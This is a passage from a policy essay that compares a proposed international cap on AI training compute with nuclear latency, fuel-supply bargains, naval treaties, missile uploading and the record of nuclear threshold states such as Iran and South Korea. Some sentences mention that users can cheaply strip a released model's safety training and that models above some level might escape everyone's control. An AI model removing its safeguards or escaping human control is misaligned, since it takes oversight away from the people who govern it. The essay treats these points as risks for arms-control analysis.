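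The five limits also differ in what remains when the agreement collapses. A cap on training runs leaves no physical barrier to larger runs, but a small stock of chips stays small until factories produce more. Someone who expects the agreement to fail within ten years should therefore care much more about how many chips it lets countries accumulate than about the exact FLOP limit on training runs.

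### Fuel without enrichment

The last row of the table concerns countries that don't train large models yet. Other countries could let them use AI systems if they agree not to build their own, which would keep them years from a breakout. Scher and colleagues list access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses among the inducements to join, and Plan A includes a similar offer.

Nuclear suppliers have tried the same bargain. They can guarantee a country's reactor fuel and ask it to forgo an enrichment plant, which it doesn't need to generate electricity. In its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and it now runs four reactors on imported fuel. American officials called this promise the "gold standard" and hoped that other countries would follow. Taiwan made a similar promise, but few others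 have, and Saudi Arabia resisted one for years. The Emirates also kept the right to ask for new terms if the United States gave a neighbor a better deal.

The IAEA set up a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough for the core of one large reactor. A country can buy from the reserve if its supplier cuts it off for political reasons. Buyers don't have to give up enrichment, because many governments regard it as a right under the NPT and would have rejected the scheme otherwise. The reserve received its uranium in 2019, and no country is known to have bought from it.

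Iran shows the limits of fuel guarantees. Russia supplies the fuel for the country's only power reactor, at Bushehr, and takes it back after use. Iran built enrichment plants anyway, although before the 2025 strikes they were still too small to fuel that one reactor. Holdren thinks Iran probably wanted several things, including a weapons option, insurance against a Russian cutoff and a start towards fueling future reactors. A guarantee can remove the need for insurance if the country trusts it, but it doesn't address the desire for a weapons option.

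Countries that can already buy fuel on the open market gain little from a fuel guarantee, and those that most fear a cutoff are the least likely to trust it. The offer works best for a country like the United Arab Emirates, which wanted reactors quickly and had no enrichment program to give up. This suggests making a similar offer for AI early, before a country has spent heavily on its own laboratories and chips.

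Access to AI is also easier to cut off than a supply of reactor fuel. A reactor runs for a year or more on the fuel already inside it, so a country has time to find another supplier. If a company in California runs the model, it can block a whole country within minutes. Suppliers could make their promise of access more credible by giving the country its own copy of the weights, but the country would then have a starting point for a breakout.

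Low-enriched fuel creates the same difficulty. A year's supply for a large reactor, about 20 tons at 5 percent, holds enough partly enriched uranium for about forty bombs, with 71 percent of the enrichment work already done. Suppliers can sell it fairly safely because the buyer has no centrifuges to do the rest. A country with a copy of a strong model and only a few monitored chips would be in a similar position, but if it had a large data center, the copy would shorten its breakout time.

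## The view that the nuclear comparison misleads

The Iran negotiators could bargain over how many months a breakout would take because they knew how much enriched uranium a bomb needs. AI has no equivalent quantity, and some writers think this is one of several differences that make nuclear history a poor guide. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept that both technologies need scarce physical inputs, fissile material for one and advanced chips for the other, but argue that the important similarities end there. If so, we may learn little about how dangerous a capped world would be by counting threshold states and estimating their breakout times.

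### Where the line is

A country either has a working bomb or doesn't, and a successful test shows that it does. India called its 1974 explosion peaceful, but other governments knew what had happened and on which day. In response, the main exporters of nuclear equipment formed a group to tighten controls on their sales.

Nobody has agreed on an equivalent event for AI. Finke considers a treaty that would prohibit particular abilities, such as a system copying itself without help, but knows of no definition that a developer couldn't get around. Finke therefore falls back on a compute limit, which is easier to check but only roughly tracks the danger.

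Nuclear thresholds are partly conventions too. The NPT recognizes a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a device before 1967, so India can't become one under the treaty however many warheads it builds. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb, though a skilled designer might need less. These numbers work because governments agreed on them, and a FLOP limit could work the same way. But the IAEA's figure is fairly close to what a bomb takes, while a FLOP limit could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Governments could therefore agree on a limit without knowing how close a state at that limit is to dangerous AI.

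### Seeing how close a rival is

An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that governments probably won't know when a rival is about to build superintelligence. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American observers with its cheap and capable models, much as the Soviet satellite Sputnik had in 1957. The essay contrasts this with the first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949. Aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive dust in the following days and weeks, and even then some senior American officials refused to believe that the Soviets had tested a bomb. A new AI system would not leave physical evidence like this, and people might take a long time to agree that it was superintelligent.

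This contrast is a little unfair to AI, because the filters detected a finished bomb. Governments have also misjudged progress towards a bomb by years. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953, which was badly wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's program was much further along than Western agencies had believed. The difference is that a nuclear test corrects the mistake, but states don't always carry one out, and South Africa built its six bombs without a confirmed test.

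The Modern War Institute essay also gives a reason to worry less. The bomb had its full effect on the day the United States used it, whereas electricity and the internet took years or decades to change economies. If superintelligence spreads through armies and industries that slowly, a few weeks' lead gives little advantage and Schelling's rearmament race becomes much less urgent. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion would reply that a superintelligent system could do much of the work of reorganizing armies and industries itself. The essay leaves both possibilities open.

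### Copies

A thief can copy a model's weights in hours, whereas each additional kilogram of enriched uranium takes more work in the centrifuges. Klyman and Piliero point out that other governments can usually notice when reactors, centrifuges and specialists cross a border, but that nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it. Users can also cheaply remove a released model's safety training by training it a little further on dangerous data.

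Copying makes threshold states harder to count. A state that steals a model trained at the cap can skip that training, and with enough chips it could train the model further. But a rival could also steal a model from a government that broke the agreement, and that government could then lose its lead. Copying therefore makes more breakouts possible, while making each one less likely to produce a lasting monopoly.

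Nuclear knowledge has spread by theft too. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he worked for a subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco. Pakistan used them for its program, and Khan's network later supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received drawings of a warhead, but it still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its program in 2003.

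Stolen weights are more useful than stolen drawings, because they are the finished product and run on far fewer chips than it took to train them. But as long as everyone respects the cap, the only weights to steal are those of permitted models. Building a forbidden model still takes chips, which stolen weights don't provide.

### Companies

Klyman and Piliero cite a count showing that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. The nuclear literature mostly studies decisions by governments. Narang, for instance, bases his typology partly on whether a country's leaders agree on wanting the bomb. A company might exceed a compute cap for commercial reasons before any minister had considered whether to do so.

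Governments have dealt with private owners before. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space, and Klyman and Piliero suggest something similar for AI. Location can also matter more than ownership, as with the Japanese utilities' plutonium in Britain. Likewise, an American company's data center abroad adds mainly to the breakout capacity of whichever government can send troops into it.

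This doesn't address the companies' motives. Japan's electric utilities would earn nothing from a bomb, so they have never had a commercial reason to want one. An AI company at the cap might expect most of its future profit to come from the next, larger model. It would then have good reason to lobby for a higher cap or for its country's withdrawal, and nuclear hedging offers little guidance on how a government would resist that pressure.

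### Technologies that are hard to inspect

In 2023 Volpe and another political scientist, Jane Vaynman, argued that a technology's civilian uses help determine whether governments can limit its military ones. They start from the problem that every inspection has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but a government won't allow one that would reveal too many of its other secrets.

Two properties of a technology affect how severe this problem is. Vaynman and Volpe call the first distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how factories make it, how armed forces deploy it and how fast an owner could convert it. If the two uses look alike, inspectors need closer access. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. An inspector who visits a drone factory to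 look for one forbidden type may learn how the company makes all the others.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, some of which changed category over time. The table gives examples from each category.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions look different | Long-range missiles since about 1970: governments agreed on limits with few technical obstacles | Warships: governments agreed on limits, but with little or no inspection |
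| Military and civilian versions look alike | Uranium enrichment: governments agreed on limits with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: governments agreed on almost nothing |

Enrichment is in the lower left. Inspectors have to go inside the plants, but they learn little there about the country's tanks or its car industry. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. They still thought inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack by showing that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

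Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the lower right, which they call the "dead zone". Among the technologies there, only biotechnology produced an arms control treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The treaty has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments should limit how others use such technologies instead of who may have them. Klyman and Piliero recommend much the same, and cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks. The drawback, which Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, is that governments can respond only after the damage is done. Responding afterward is of little use against a system that its makers might be unable to control.

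Their conclusion about AI is a forecast, since the 24 technologies don't include it. They also left out components such as microprocessors, which a compute cap would count. Under a cap, inspectors would have to separate training from the running of finished models, which happens on the same chips. They wouldn't have to separate military from civilian work, because a cap prohibits any large enough training run, whoever ordered it. AI training therefore still scores low on distinguishability, and it scores high on integration because a data center may hold the secrets of thousands of customers. On this analysis, the main difference from enrichment is how much a government would reveal by letting inspectors in.

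A technology's position can also change. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet Union launched space rockets and missiles from the same pads and refused the inspections needed to tell them apart. By the early 1970s both countries kept their missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known sites. The two governments then agreed to limits without on-site inspections. A compute agreement might try to produce a similar change by requiring companies to train models in separate buildings that hold no customer data.

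### Chips and centrifuges

In one respect, AI compute is easier to control than uranium enrichment. A government can build a centrifuge from strong aluminum or steel, magnets, bearings and electronics, all of which many countries make for other purposes. Khan's network used a Malaysian workshop to make centrifuge parts for Libya. American and British intelligence traced one shipment, and German and Italian authorities stopped the ship in 2003. Iran learned to make its own centrifuges despite years of sanctions.

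A few governments acting together could stop most of the world from acquiring new AI chips, which nuclear suppliers could never do with centrifuges, because so few companies make the chips and their key parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, and it depends on ASML's printing machines. ASML buys the mirrors for its most advanced machines from one German company, Zeiss. Only three companies, two in South Korea and one in the United States, make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

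However, chips are much easier to obtain once someone has made them. Companies buy them by the thousand for ordinary business, and Klyman and Piliero note that Nvidia has repeatedly found ways around American export controls. The United States and its allies also control most of the bottlenecks, which gives China a strong reason to build its own supply chain. Huawei already sells AI chips made in China without ASML's most advanced machines, although these chips are less efficient. An agreement that relied on the bottlenecks for ten or fifteen years would have to assume that China hadn't developed its own alternatives by then.

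### What a state at the limit already has

The nuclear comparison can make the AI cap look safer than it is, because it implies that nothing dangerous exists until a state breaks out. Japan has plutonium but no bomb, and it gets no day-to-day use from the plutonium. A state at the AI cap, by contrast, already has powerful models that its companies and armed forces use all the time. Some of these legal models may be dangerous, for instance if they can find weaknesses in a rival's computer networks, and they may also help researchers build the next generation.

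However, a government with useful models has less reason to take extreme risks to get better ones. Glaser argued similarly that, under nuclear disarmament, states with a few hidden warheads can tolerate small violations. This calming effect would depend on whether models at the cap can protect a country against a stronger system, which nobody knows yet.

Naval and nuclear arms limits may be closer to a compute cap than nuclear latency is, because they let the parties keep some of what was limited. The main naval powers capped their fleets in the 1920s and 1930s, and the United States and Russia have capped their long-range nuclear weapons since the 1990s.

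### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battle cruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It limited new battleships to 35,000 tons each and largely stopped their construction for ten years. The London treaty of 1930 extended the pause to 1936 and limited smaller ships. Neither treaty provided for inspections, because a battleship takes years to build and looks unlike anything else in a shipyard.

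Tonnage was about as imperfect a measure of naval power as FLOP are of an AI model's ability. Designers used welding and lighter engines to fit more guns and armor into the permitted weight, and Italy built cruisers well above the weight it declared. Navies also shifted construction to types of ship that the treaty restricted less. The United States finished two half-built battle cruisers as the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, as the treaty allowed, and carriers later mattered more than battleships in the Pacific war. Under a compute cap, developers would similarly seek gains from better methods and from letting finished models reason for longer.

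The naval powers also prepared for the end of the limits. Japan gave its *Mogami*-class cruisers six-inch guns to comply with the 1930 treaty, but designed the ships to take eight-inch guns, which it installed after the limits lapsed. American designers gave the battleship *North Carolina* 14-inch gun turrets that builders could replace with 16-inch ones if Japan refused a proposed new limit. Japan refused, and the ship got the larger guns.

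Japan resented being limited to 60 percent of the American tonnage. In December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice so it could leave as soon as the treaty's first term ended. It didn't have to give a reason, as Finke notes, and its notice ended the treaty for everyone. Japanese designers were already working on the *Yamato*, a battleship about 1.8 times the treaty's weight limit. Construction began in November 1937 and finished in December 1941, seven years after the notice.

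If an AI cap failed in the same way, a party unhappy with its share would announce that it was leaving, and the largest economy would probably win the slow race that followed. But the slow naval race still ended in war. In 1940 Congress authorized an expansion of the American fleet by about 70 percent. Japanese planners estimated that their own fleet, about 70 percent as strong as the American one in late 1941, would be only about 30 percent as strong by 1944. That gave them a reason to attack early, although the war in China and the American oil embargo probably mattered more than the end of the naval treaties. Under Plan A, the United States would still hold more compute than China in 2040, so China might face a similar choice if it expected the gap to widen after the cap collapsed.

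### Spare room on missiles

Many long-range missiles can carry several warheads. Under a treaty that limits warheads, a country can load fewer than its missiles can hold and store the rest. If the treaty ends, the country can put the stored warheads back on the missiles, which specialists call uploading.

The 1991 START treaty addressed this by usually assigning each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, whatever a particular missile carried, and by restricting how far a country could lower that number by removing warheads. New START, which took effect in 2011, counted the warheads actually on deployed missiles, which was more accurate but left more room to add warheads later. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers, and 800 launchers in total, including those not in use. The limit on total launchers was meant to make a quick expansion harder.

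The upload estimates below come from the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, an analysis of the treaty's expiry.

| Force | Warheads it could add | Time or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| American land-based missiles | Up to 400 | A lot of time and labor |
| American submarines | 400 to 500 realistically, 800 to 900 at most | Many months, as each submarine has to return to port |
| American bombers | Up to 800 | Days or weeks for those stored at the bases |
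| Russian land-based missiles | About 400 | Constraints like the American ones |
| Russian submarines | 200 to 300 | Fewer choices of target with fully loaded missiles |
| Russian bombers | Hundreds | Fairly quick |

Each side could nearly double its deployed arsenal, although the Federation of American Scientists considers a maximum upload highly unlikely.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Russia had offered to keep observing its limits for another year. President Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea but apparently never answered formally. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August. In November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no cuts,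 according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*.

The two sides disagree about how spare capacity affected the treaty. In Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), a report by Russian state media, a Russian ambassador blamed Washington for the lapse. He claimed that the United States had declared itself ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", apparently meaning its ability to upload. By contrast, Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiations on New START, warned senators that Russia could sprint ahead in a race to upload, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Her reasoning gives the slower side a motive to keep the limits, while the ambassador's claim, if true, shows how a side that trusts its spare capacity may stop wanting them.

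Russia's conduct before the treaty expired is more reassuring. It stopped sharing data in 2023, yet the United States found no large-scale activity above the limits afterwards, though Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Each country had enough warheads on submarines to retaliate however many the other loaded onto its missiles, so neither could gain much by adding warheads first. Judging by this case, a collapse would lead to a gradual and expensive buildup, with time to negotiate.

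A state at the AI cap with many spare chips is much like a country with half-empty missiles, because it can quickly exceed the limit with equipment it already owns. If the larger models are only somewhat better, its rivals can respond as Russia and the United States could, by waiting to see what it does and then matching it. But the case for a compute cap rests on the fear that models above some level would be different in kind, and would let one party dominate the others or would escape everyone's control. The nuclear and naval examples don't involve a change of that kind, since 3,000 warheads don't let a country disarm an opponent that can hide its submarines, and the *Yamato* was a larger version of existing battleships. If such a level exists and a state at the cap can reach it, Schelling's race between disarmed powers remains the better comparison.

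## What happened to states that reached the nuclear threshold

If Schelling was right, governments close to building a bomb should have made each other nervous, and some should have rushed to finish first. If Fuhrmann is right, being close should have protected them from attack. About thirty states have been able to make bomb material at some point since 1939. Their history is enough to test both predictions, but probably not enough to settle the argument.

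### Who has had the capability

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) compiled the standard list of latent nuclear states in *Almost nuclear*. They count a state as latent if it has at least one working enrichment or reprocessing plant of any size, because producing fissile material is the hardest step in making a bomb. They searched the records of the 69 countries that had run a research reactor, reasoning that a state without one was very unlikely to enrich uranium, and required two independent sources for each plant. They found 241 plants in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. Ten of those countries built nuclear weapons. A newer release of the data has 253 entries.

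Earlier counts were much looser. Sagan (2010) quotes a Greenpeace claim that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within several months. One academic index scored countries on factors such as their engineers, uranium deposits and electricity output. Fuhrmann and Tkach point out that it gave Colombia and Peru the highest possible score for 2001, although neither could make fissile material. Counting every country that owns some AI chips would similarly inflate the number of AI threshold states.

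Many of the 31 countries built their plants because they already wanted a weapon, so the fact that ten of them got one doesn't show that latency leads to the bomb about a third of the time. By Fuhrmann and Tkach's count, 22 of the 31 built plants at least partly for military purposes, including all ten nuclear-armed states. None of the nine countries with purely civilian plants has built a bomb, but this is partly a matter of definition. The dataset classes a plant as military if it made material for bombs, so a country that converted a civilian plant would have changed groups. The twelve countries that built plants with some military purpose and still ended up without a weapon are more informative.

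States can also move away from the threshold. Belgium hosted a multinational reprocessing plant that closed in 1974, inspectors dismantled Iraq's enrichment program after the 1991 Gulf War, and Libya handed over its centrifuges. In 1987, the peak year, 22 countries were running 99 plants, so the other nine had closed theirs or not yet opened them. The number of countries with working plants hardly changed between the early 1970s and 2012, so the number of threshold states can stay stable under a long-lived agreement. But nuclear suppliers were trying to keep that number down, whereas Plan A would spread AI technology on purpose.

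### Whether latency protects a state

Fuhrmann and Tkach used their list for a first test of whether latency deters. They took every ordered pair of countries in every year from 1945 to 2000, so France's behavior towards Spain in 1960 was one observation and Spain's towards France was another. For each observation, they checked whether the first country had started a militarized dispute with the second, meaning that it threatened, displayed or used force. They estimated the probability of a dispute with a statistical model from an earlier study of nuclear weapons and conflict, adding latency as a possible cause.

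Latent states were nearly 40 percent less likely to be the target of a dispute than otherwise average states without latency. The result held when Fuhrmann and Tkach controlled for whether the target was pursuing a bomb. Latent states also seemed 77 percent more likely to start disputes. But states with active weapons programs started more disputes, and once the model included those programs, the difference between states with and without latency was no longer statistically significant.

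The 40 percent figure is a correlation, as Fuhrmann and Tkach stress. Many latent states were rich, and several had American protection, so their neighbors may have left them alone for reasons the model captures only roughly. The test also treats all plants alike, though about two in five were laboratories. An aggressor is unlikely to have worried as much about Romania's single facility as about Japan's.

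Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, concluded nearly the opposite, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They compared several measures of latency with a range of military and bargaining outcomes. They expected latency to do more harm than good to the economy and security of Iran, which was then two years into the nuclear deal, and that forecast has held up well. But enmity could explain the general link between latency and coercion, because a state with powerful enemies is likely both to want enrichment plants and to suffer coercion.

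The two studies may disagree because they measure different things. A latent state could face fewer armed threats from its neighbors but more economic pressure from the United States. Both studies also average over states in very different positions. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) argues that states bargain best with a moderate amount of latency, a pattern that comparing all latent states with all others would hide. *Atomic Ambiguity* (Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark 2022), which covers only US treatment of latent states, found a significant link between openly declared, laboratory-sized plants and US offers of cooperation. There are also only about thirty latent states to study, so a few countries can change an average substantially.

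Fuhrmann's 2024 book, *Influence Without Arms*, falls between these positions. He tests latency's effects on conflict and on how closely other countries align their foreign policies with the latent state's. He finds that latency can deter attacks and bring influence, but can also provoke conflict and arms races, depending largely on whether the state shows restraint. This would reconcile much of the evidence. But restraint is hard to judge, because it depends partly on how rivals see it, and once a country has been bombed, people tend to conclude in hindsight that it showed too little.

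In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a government attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and tested what set the targets apart. Attackers mostly chose countries they had already fought, highly autocratic countries, and countries whose foreign policies differed sharply from their own. The results contradict the common argument that fear of retaliation or foreign condemnation holds attackers back. Such attacks are rare, and the list of cases is probably incomplete because governments don't always leave a record of attacks they considered but decided against.

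The Netherlands has enriched uranium on a commercial scale for decades, and no government is known to have planned to bomb its plants. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, when neither country was close to a weapon. Governments seem to have chosen targets based more on who owned a plant than on how quickly it could produce a bomb. If they treat data centers the same way, a compute cap that leaves many states at the threshold will be most dangerous where some of those states are already enemies.

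### Power reactors and weapons programs

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) tested the common assumption that a civilian nuclear industry leads a country towards nuclear weapons, using data on each country in each year from 1954 to 2000. He looked at power reactors, not enrichment or reprocessing, so his findings cover many countries that were never latent. But several states gained the skills and the excuse to build fuel-cycle plants from their power industries.

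The chance of starting a weapons program in a given year was 0.17 percent in a country with a working power reactor and 0.25 percent in a country without one. When reactors under construction are also counted, the comparison reverses, with 0.51 percent for countries with a reactor and 0.20 percent for those without. Miller then ran nine regressions with different measures of nuclear energy and different controls. Energy programs were associated with a lower chance of seeking weapons in seven of them, but the effect was not clearly different from zero in any of the nine. In one model, the odds of seeking weapons were 40 percent higher with an energy program, but more than seven times higher with a strong industrial base.

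These percentages are based on very few weapons programs. The group with working reactors has 592 observations and only one program, Argentina's, which accounts for the 0.17 percent. Including reactors under construction brings the group to 780 observations and four programs. One or two more programs would have changed the results noticeably, and Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power. The results are good evidence that reactors don't make states much more likely to seek nuclear weapons, but they can't rule out a modest effect.

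Among states that sought the bomb, those with a nuclear energy program were also not much more likely to get it. Four of the nine with one obtained a weapon, compared with three of the eight without one.

Miller's explanation is political. A nuclear energy program involves foreign suppliers, visible buildings and inspections, so other governments watch it. They can also take away their support for it. To check the first point, Miller used sixty declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were seeking weapons. Analysts underestimated progress in 51.5 percent of the assessments of countries without an energy program, compared with 14.8 percent for countries with one.

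But the analysts weren't much more accurate about countries with reactors. They overestimated progress in 48.1 percent of those assessments, compared with 15.2 percent for the rest. Subtracting overestimates and underestimates leaves about 37 percent of assessments correct for countries with reactors and 33 percent for countries without. Visible civilian activity seems to have made the US government more alarmed but not much better informed. That alarm helps prevent surprise, but in Debs and Monteiro's model it can also lead a government to attack a state that isn't building nuclear weapons.

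The alarm led to sanctions. The United States sanctioned weapon-seeking countries that had nuclear energy programs in 29 percent of the years Miller studied, compared with 8.9 percent for those without.

### Countries that came close

Sweden planned a civilian nuclear program in the 1940s that would generate electricity and yield plutonium for weapons as a side effect. By the early 1960s the two aims had come into conflict. The reactors used heavy water from the United States, and using it to make bombs would have violated the spirit of the purchase agreement. Sweden also needed a reprocessing plant, which its small power program couldn't justify until about 1975. In 1963 nuclear officials decided that reactors using ordinary water and enriched uranium would be cheaper. These reactors produced plutonium less suited to weapons, came with American inspections and needed American fuel, which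 Washington was keeping cheap to encourage this choice.

Sweden didn't build a bomb partly because of cost, but also because the governing Social Democrats were divided over it. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968, but by then commercial decisions that each looked sensible on their own had already closed off much of the path to a weapon.

Taiwan and South Korea began weapons programs before they started building power reactors in the 1970s, and the reactors made them easier to pressure. They relied on the United States for protection and fuel, and Washington threatened to withdraw both. Most of the Taiwanese officials at a 1977 meeting wanted to accept the American demands, because reactors would soon supply half of the island's electricity and the Americans controlled the fuel. Canada told South Korea that it would not supply power reactors unless South Korea gave up a planned reprocessing plant.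 Miller dates the end of both weapons programs to the late 1970s.

After Taiwan's nuclear weapons program ended, its scientists secretly resumed work in the 1980s, even though Taiwan depended on the United States about as heavily as any state could. The United States shut the program down in 1988 after Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at the nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, left for America.

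South Korea has again debated building nuclear weapons as North Korea's arsenal has grown. Polls regularly find that around seven in ten South Koreans favor a national bomb. President Yoon Suk-yeol mentioned the possibility in January 2023, and three months later the United States promised closer consultation on nuclear planning and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. His successor, Lee Jae-myung, told President Trump that South Korea had no plans for nuclear weapons, according to *Nuclear Newcomers Club*, from the Russian institute PIR Center. PIR Center still considers South Korea one of the most obvious candidates to become the next nuclear power, though it adds that the country lacks uranium mines, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants.

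The current debate in Seoul is about acquiring enrichment and reprocessing plants. In November 2025 the United States said it would support a process leading to South Korea having both for civilian use. The commercial case for enrichment is that Russia has more than 40 percent of the world's capacity, and American law bans imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, reports that countries are considering their own enrichment as insurance against fuel shortages. A South Korean enrichment plant would serve that purpose, but it would also put the country in much the same position as Japan, with far more public support for nuclear weapons.

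Argentina and Brazil were rivals under military rule, and each secretly developed uranium enrichment. After both countries returned to civilian government in the 1980s, their presidents toured each other's plants. In 1991 the two governments created a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to check the other's facilities. Neither country had to give up enrichment, and Brazil still makes some of its own reactor fuel.

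The mutual inspections between Argentina and Brazil are perhaps the nearest nuclear counterpart to two AI powers that train at a cap and inspect each other. But the two countries had little to fight about, and scholars still debate whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb. The inspections may have mostly confirmed a relationship that was already good.

India crossed the threshold slowly. It tested a device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research, and then tested nothing for 24 years. American intelligence generally judged India's progress correctly or overestimated it. The United States imposed sanctions in the late 1970s and then waived them because other interests came first. In 1995 American satellites spotted preparations for a test, and India called it off under pressure. In 1998 a new government hid the preparations better and exploded five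 devices within weeks of taking office. India had a nuclear-armed rival in China and a rival developing nuclear weapons in Pakistan, and no ally had pledged to protect it.

### Iran since 2018

While Iran kept to the nuclear deal, it enriched uranium to no more than 3.67 percent. After the United States withdrew in May 2018, Iran abandoned the deal's limits in steps, several of which followed an attack. In July 2019 it raised enrichment to about 4.5 percent. In January 2020, two days after an American drone killed General Qassem Soleimani, it announced that it would no longer observe any limit on its centrifuges. That November, gunmen killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist who had led Iran's earlier weapons work. Parliament responded with a law that required enrichment to 20 percent, which began in January 2021. In April an explosion cut the power at the Natanz enrichment plant, and within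 days Iran started enriching to 60 percent.

Iran blamed Israel for the killing of Fakhrizadeh and the explosion. If the aim was to keep Iran away from the bomb, the immediate effect was the opposite, though Iran might have raised its enrichment level anyway to gain leverage in talks with Washington. Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, so inspectors saw less as its uranium came closer to weapons grade.

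On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States joined the twelve-day campaign, which destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. By the IAEA's yardstick, that is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, slightly fewer than Holdren estimated.

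Nobody outside Iran knows for certain where that uranium is now. Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the strikes but have not returned to any of the bombed sites since. A second war began on 28 February 2026. The intense fighting wound down in April, but negotiations over the nuclear program never started, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Inspectors visited only the Bushehr power reactor that month, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

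The agency's report of 13 November 2026 lists 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched material that it can't verify. The agency also doesn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains any uranium. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the stockpile had not moved from Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. But the agency can't rule out that Iran has diverted some of it. On 19 November, Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had demanded that Iran let inspectors back in. Iran argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while the United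 States threatens to attack it.

Iran is evidence against the idea that latency deters. It was days from having enough material for a bomb, and its enemies attacked it anyway and did so again the next year. Fuhrmann's theory is compatible with this, because enriching to 60 percent without a convincing civilian purpose is hard to present as restraint. The attacks also closely fit Fuhrmann and Kreps's pattern, since Iran is an autocracy with a history of violent conflict with both attackers and a foreign policy opposed to theirs.

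The attack on Iran also created a problem for the attackers. The bombs destroyed centrifuges, the part of the program that had been slow to build. But the attack also ended the inspections that outsiders had relied on to know how much enriched uranium Iran had and where it was. As the previous sections explained, a small, easily hidden plant is enough to enrich uranium from 60 percent to weapons grade. Outsiders now have to guess whether Iran has started this last step, whereas in early June 2025 they could debate how many days it would take.

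### What held states back

Most of the restraints occurred together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. Taiwan, for example, got its protection, its reactor fuel and much of its foreign scrutiny from the same government. Still, each restraint worked in some states and failed in others, and there is often more to learn from the failures.

Alliances have the most support as an explanation for why states hold back from building nuclear weapons. Research that Gartzke and Kroenig summarize finds that security guarantees reduce a state's incentive to build its own. But the protected state has to believe the guarantee. South Korea began its weapons program after President Nixon withdrew an American division in 1971, and France, a founding member of NATO, built a bomb because it doubted that the United States would risk an attack on New York to defend Paris.

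Sanctions worked best as a threat to countries with something to lose, and only if those countries thought compliance would spare them. South Africa's leaders had little reason to stop their weapons program because they expected apartheid to keep them under sanctions either way. France never faced the threat because it tested a weapon in 1960, before the United States firmly opposed weapons programs in friendly countries. Pakistan, like India, received a waiver when the United States needed its cooperation on other matters.

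Inspectors missed most of Iraq's secret program before 1991, which led to the Additional Protocol. Allison and Herzog (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that after the reforms, inspectors and national intelligence services together kept the odds of an undetected program low. They think states hedge within the law partly because they expect to be caught if they go further. They also worry that AI will weaken this restraint by giving weapons programs expertise that used to require skilled people, while inspection agencies tend to improve only after a scandal.

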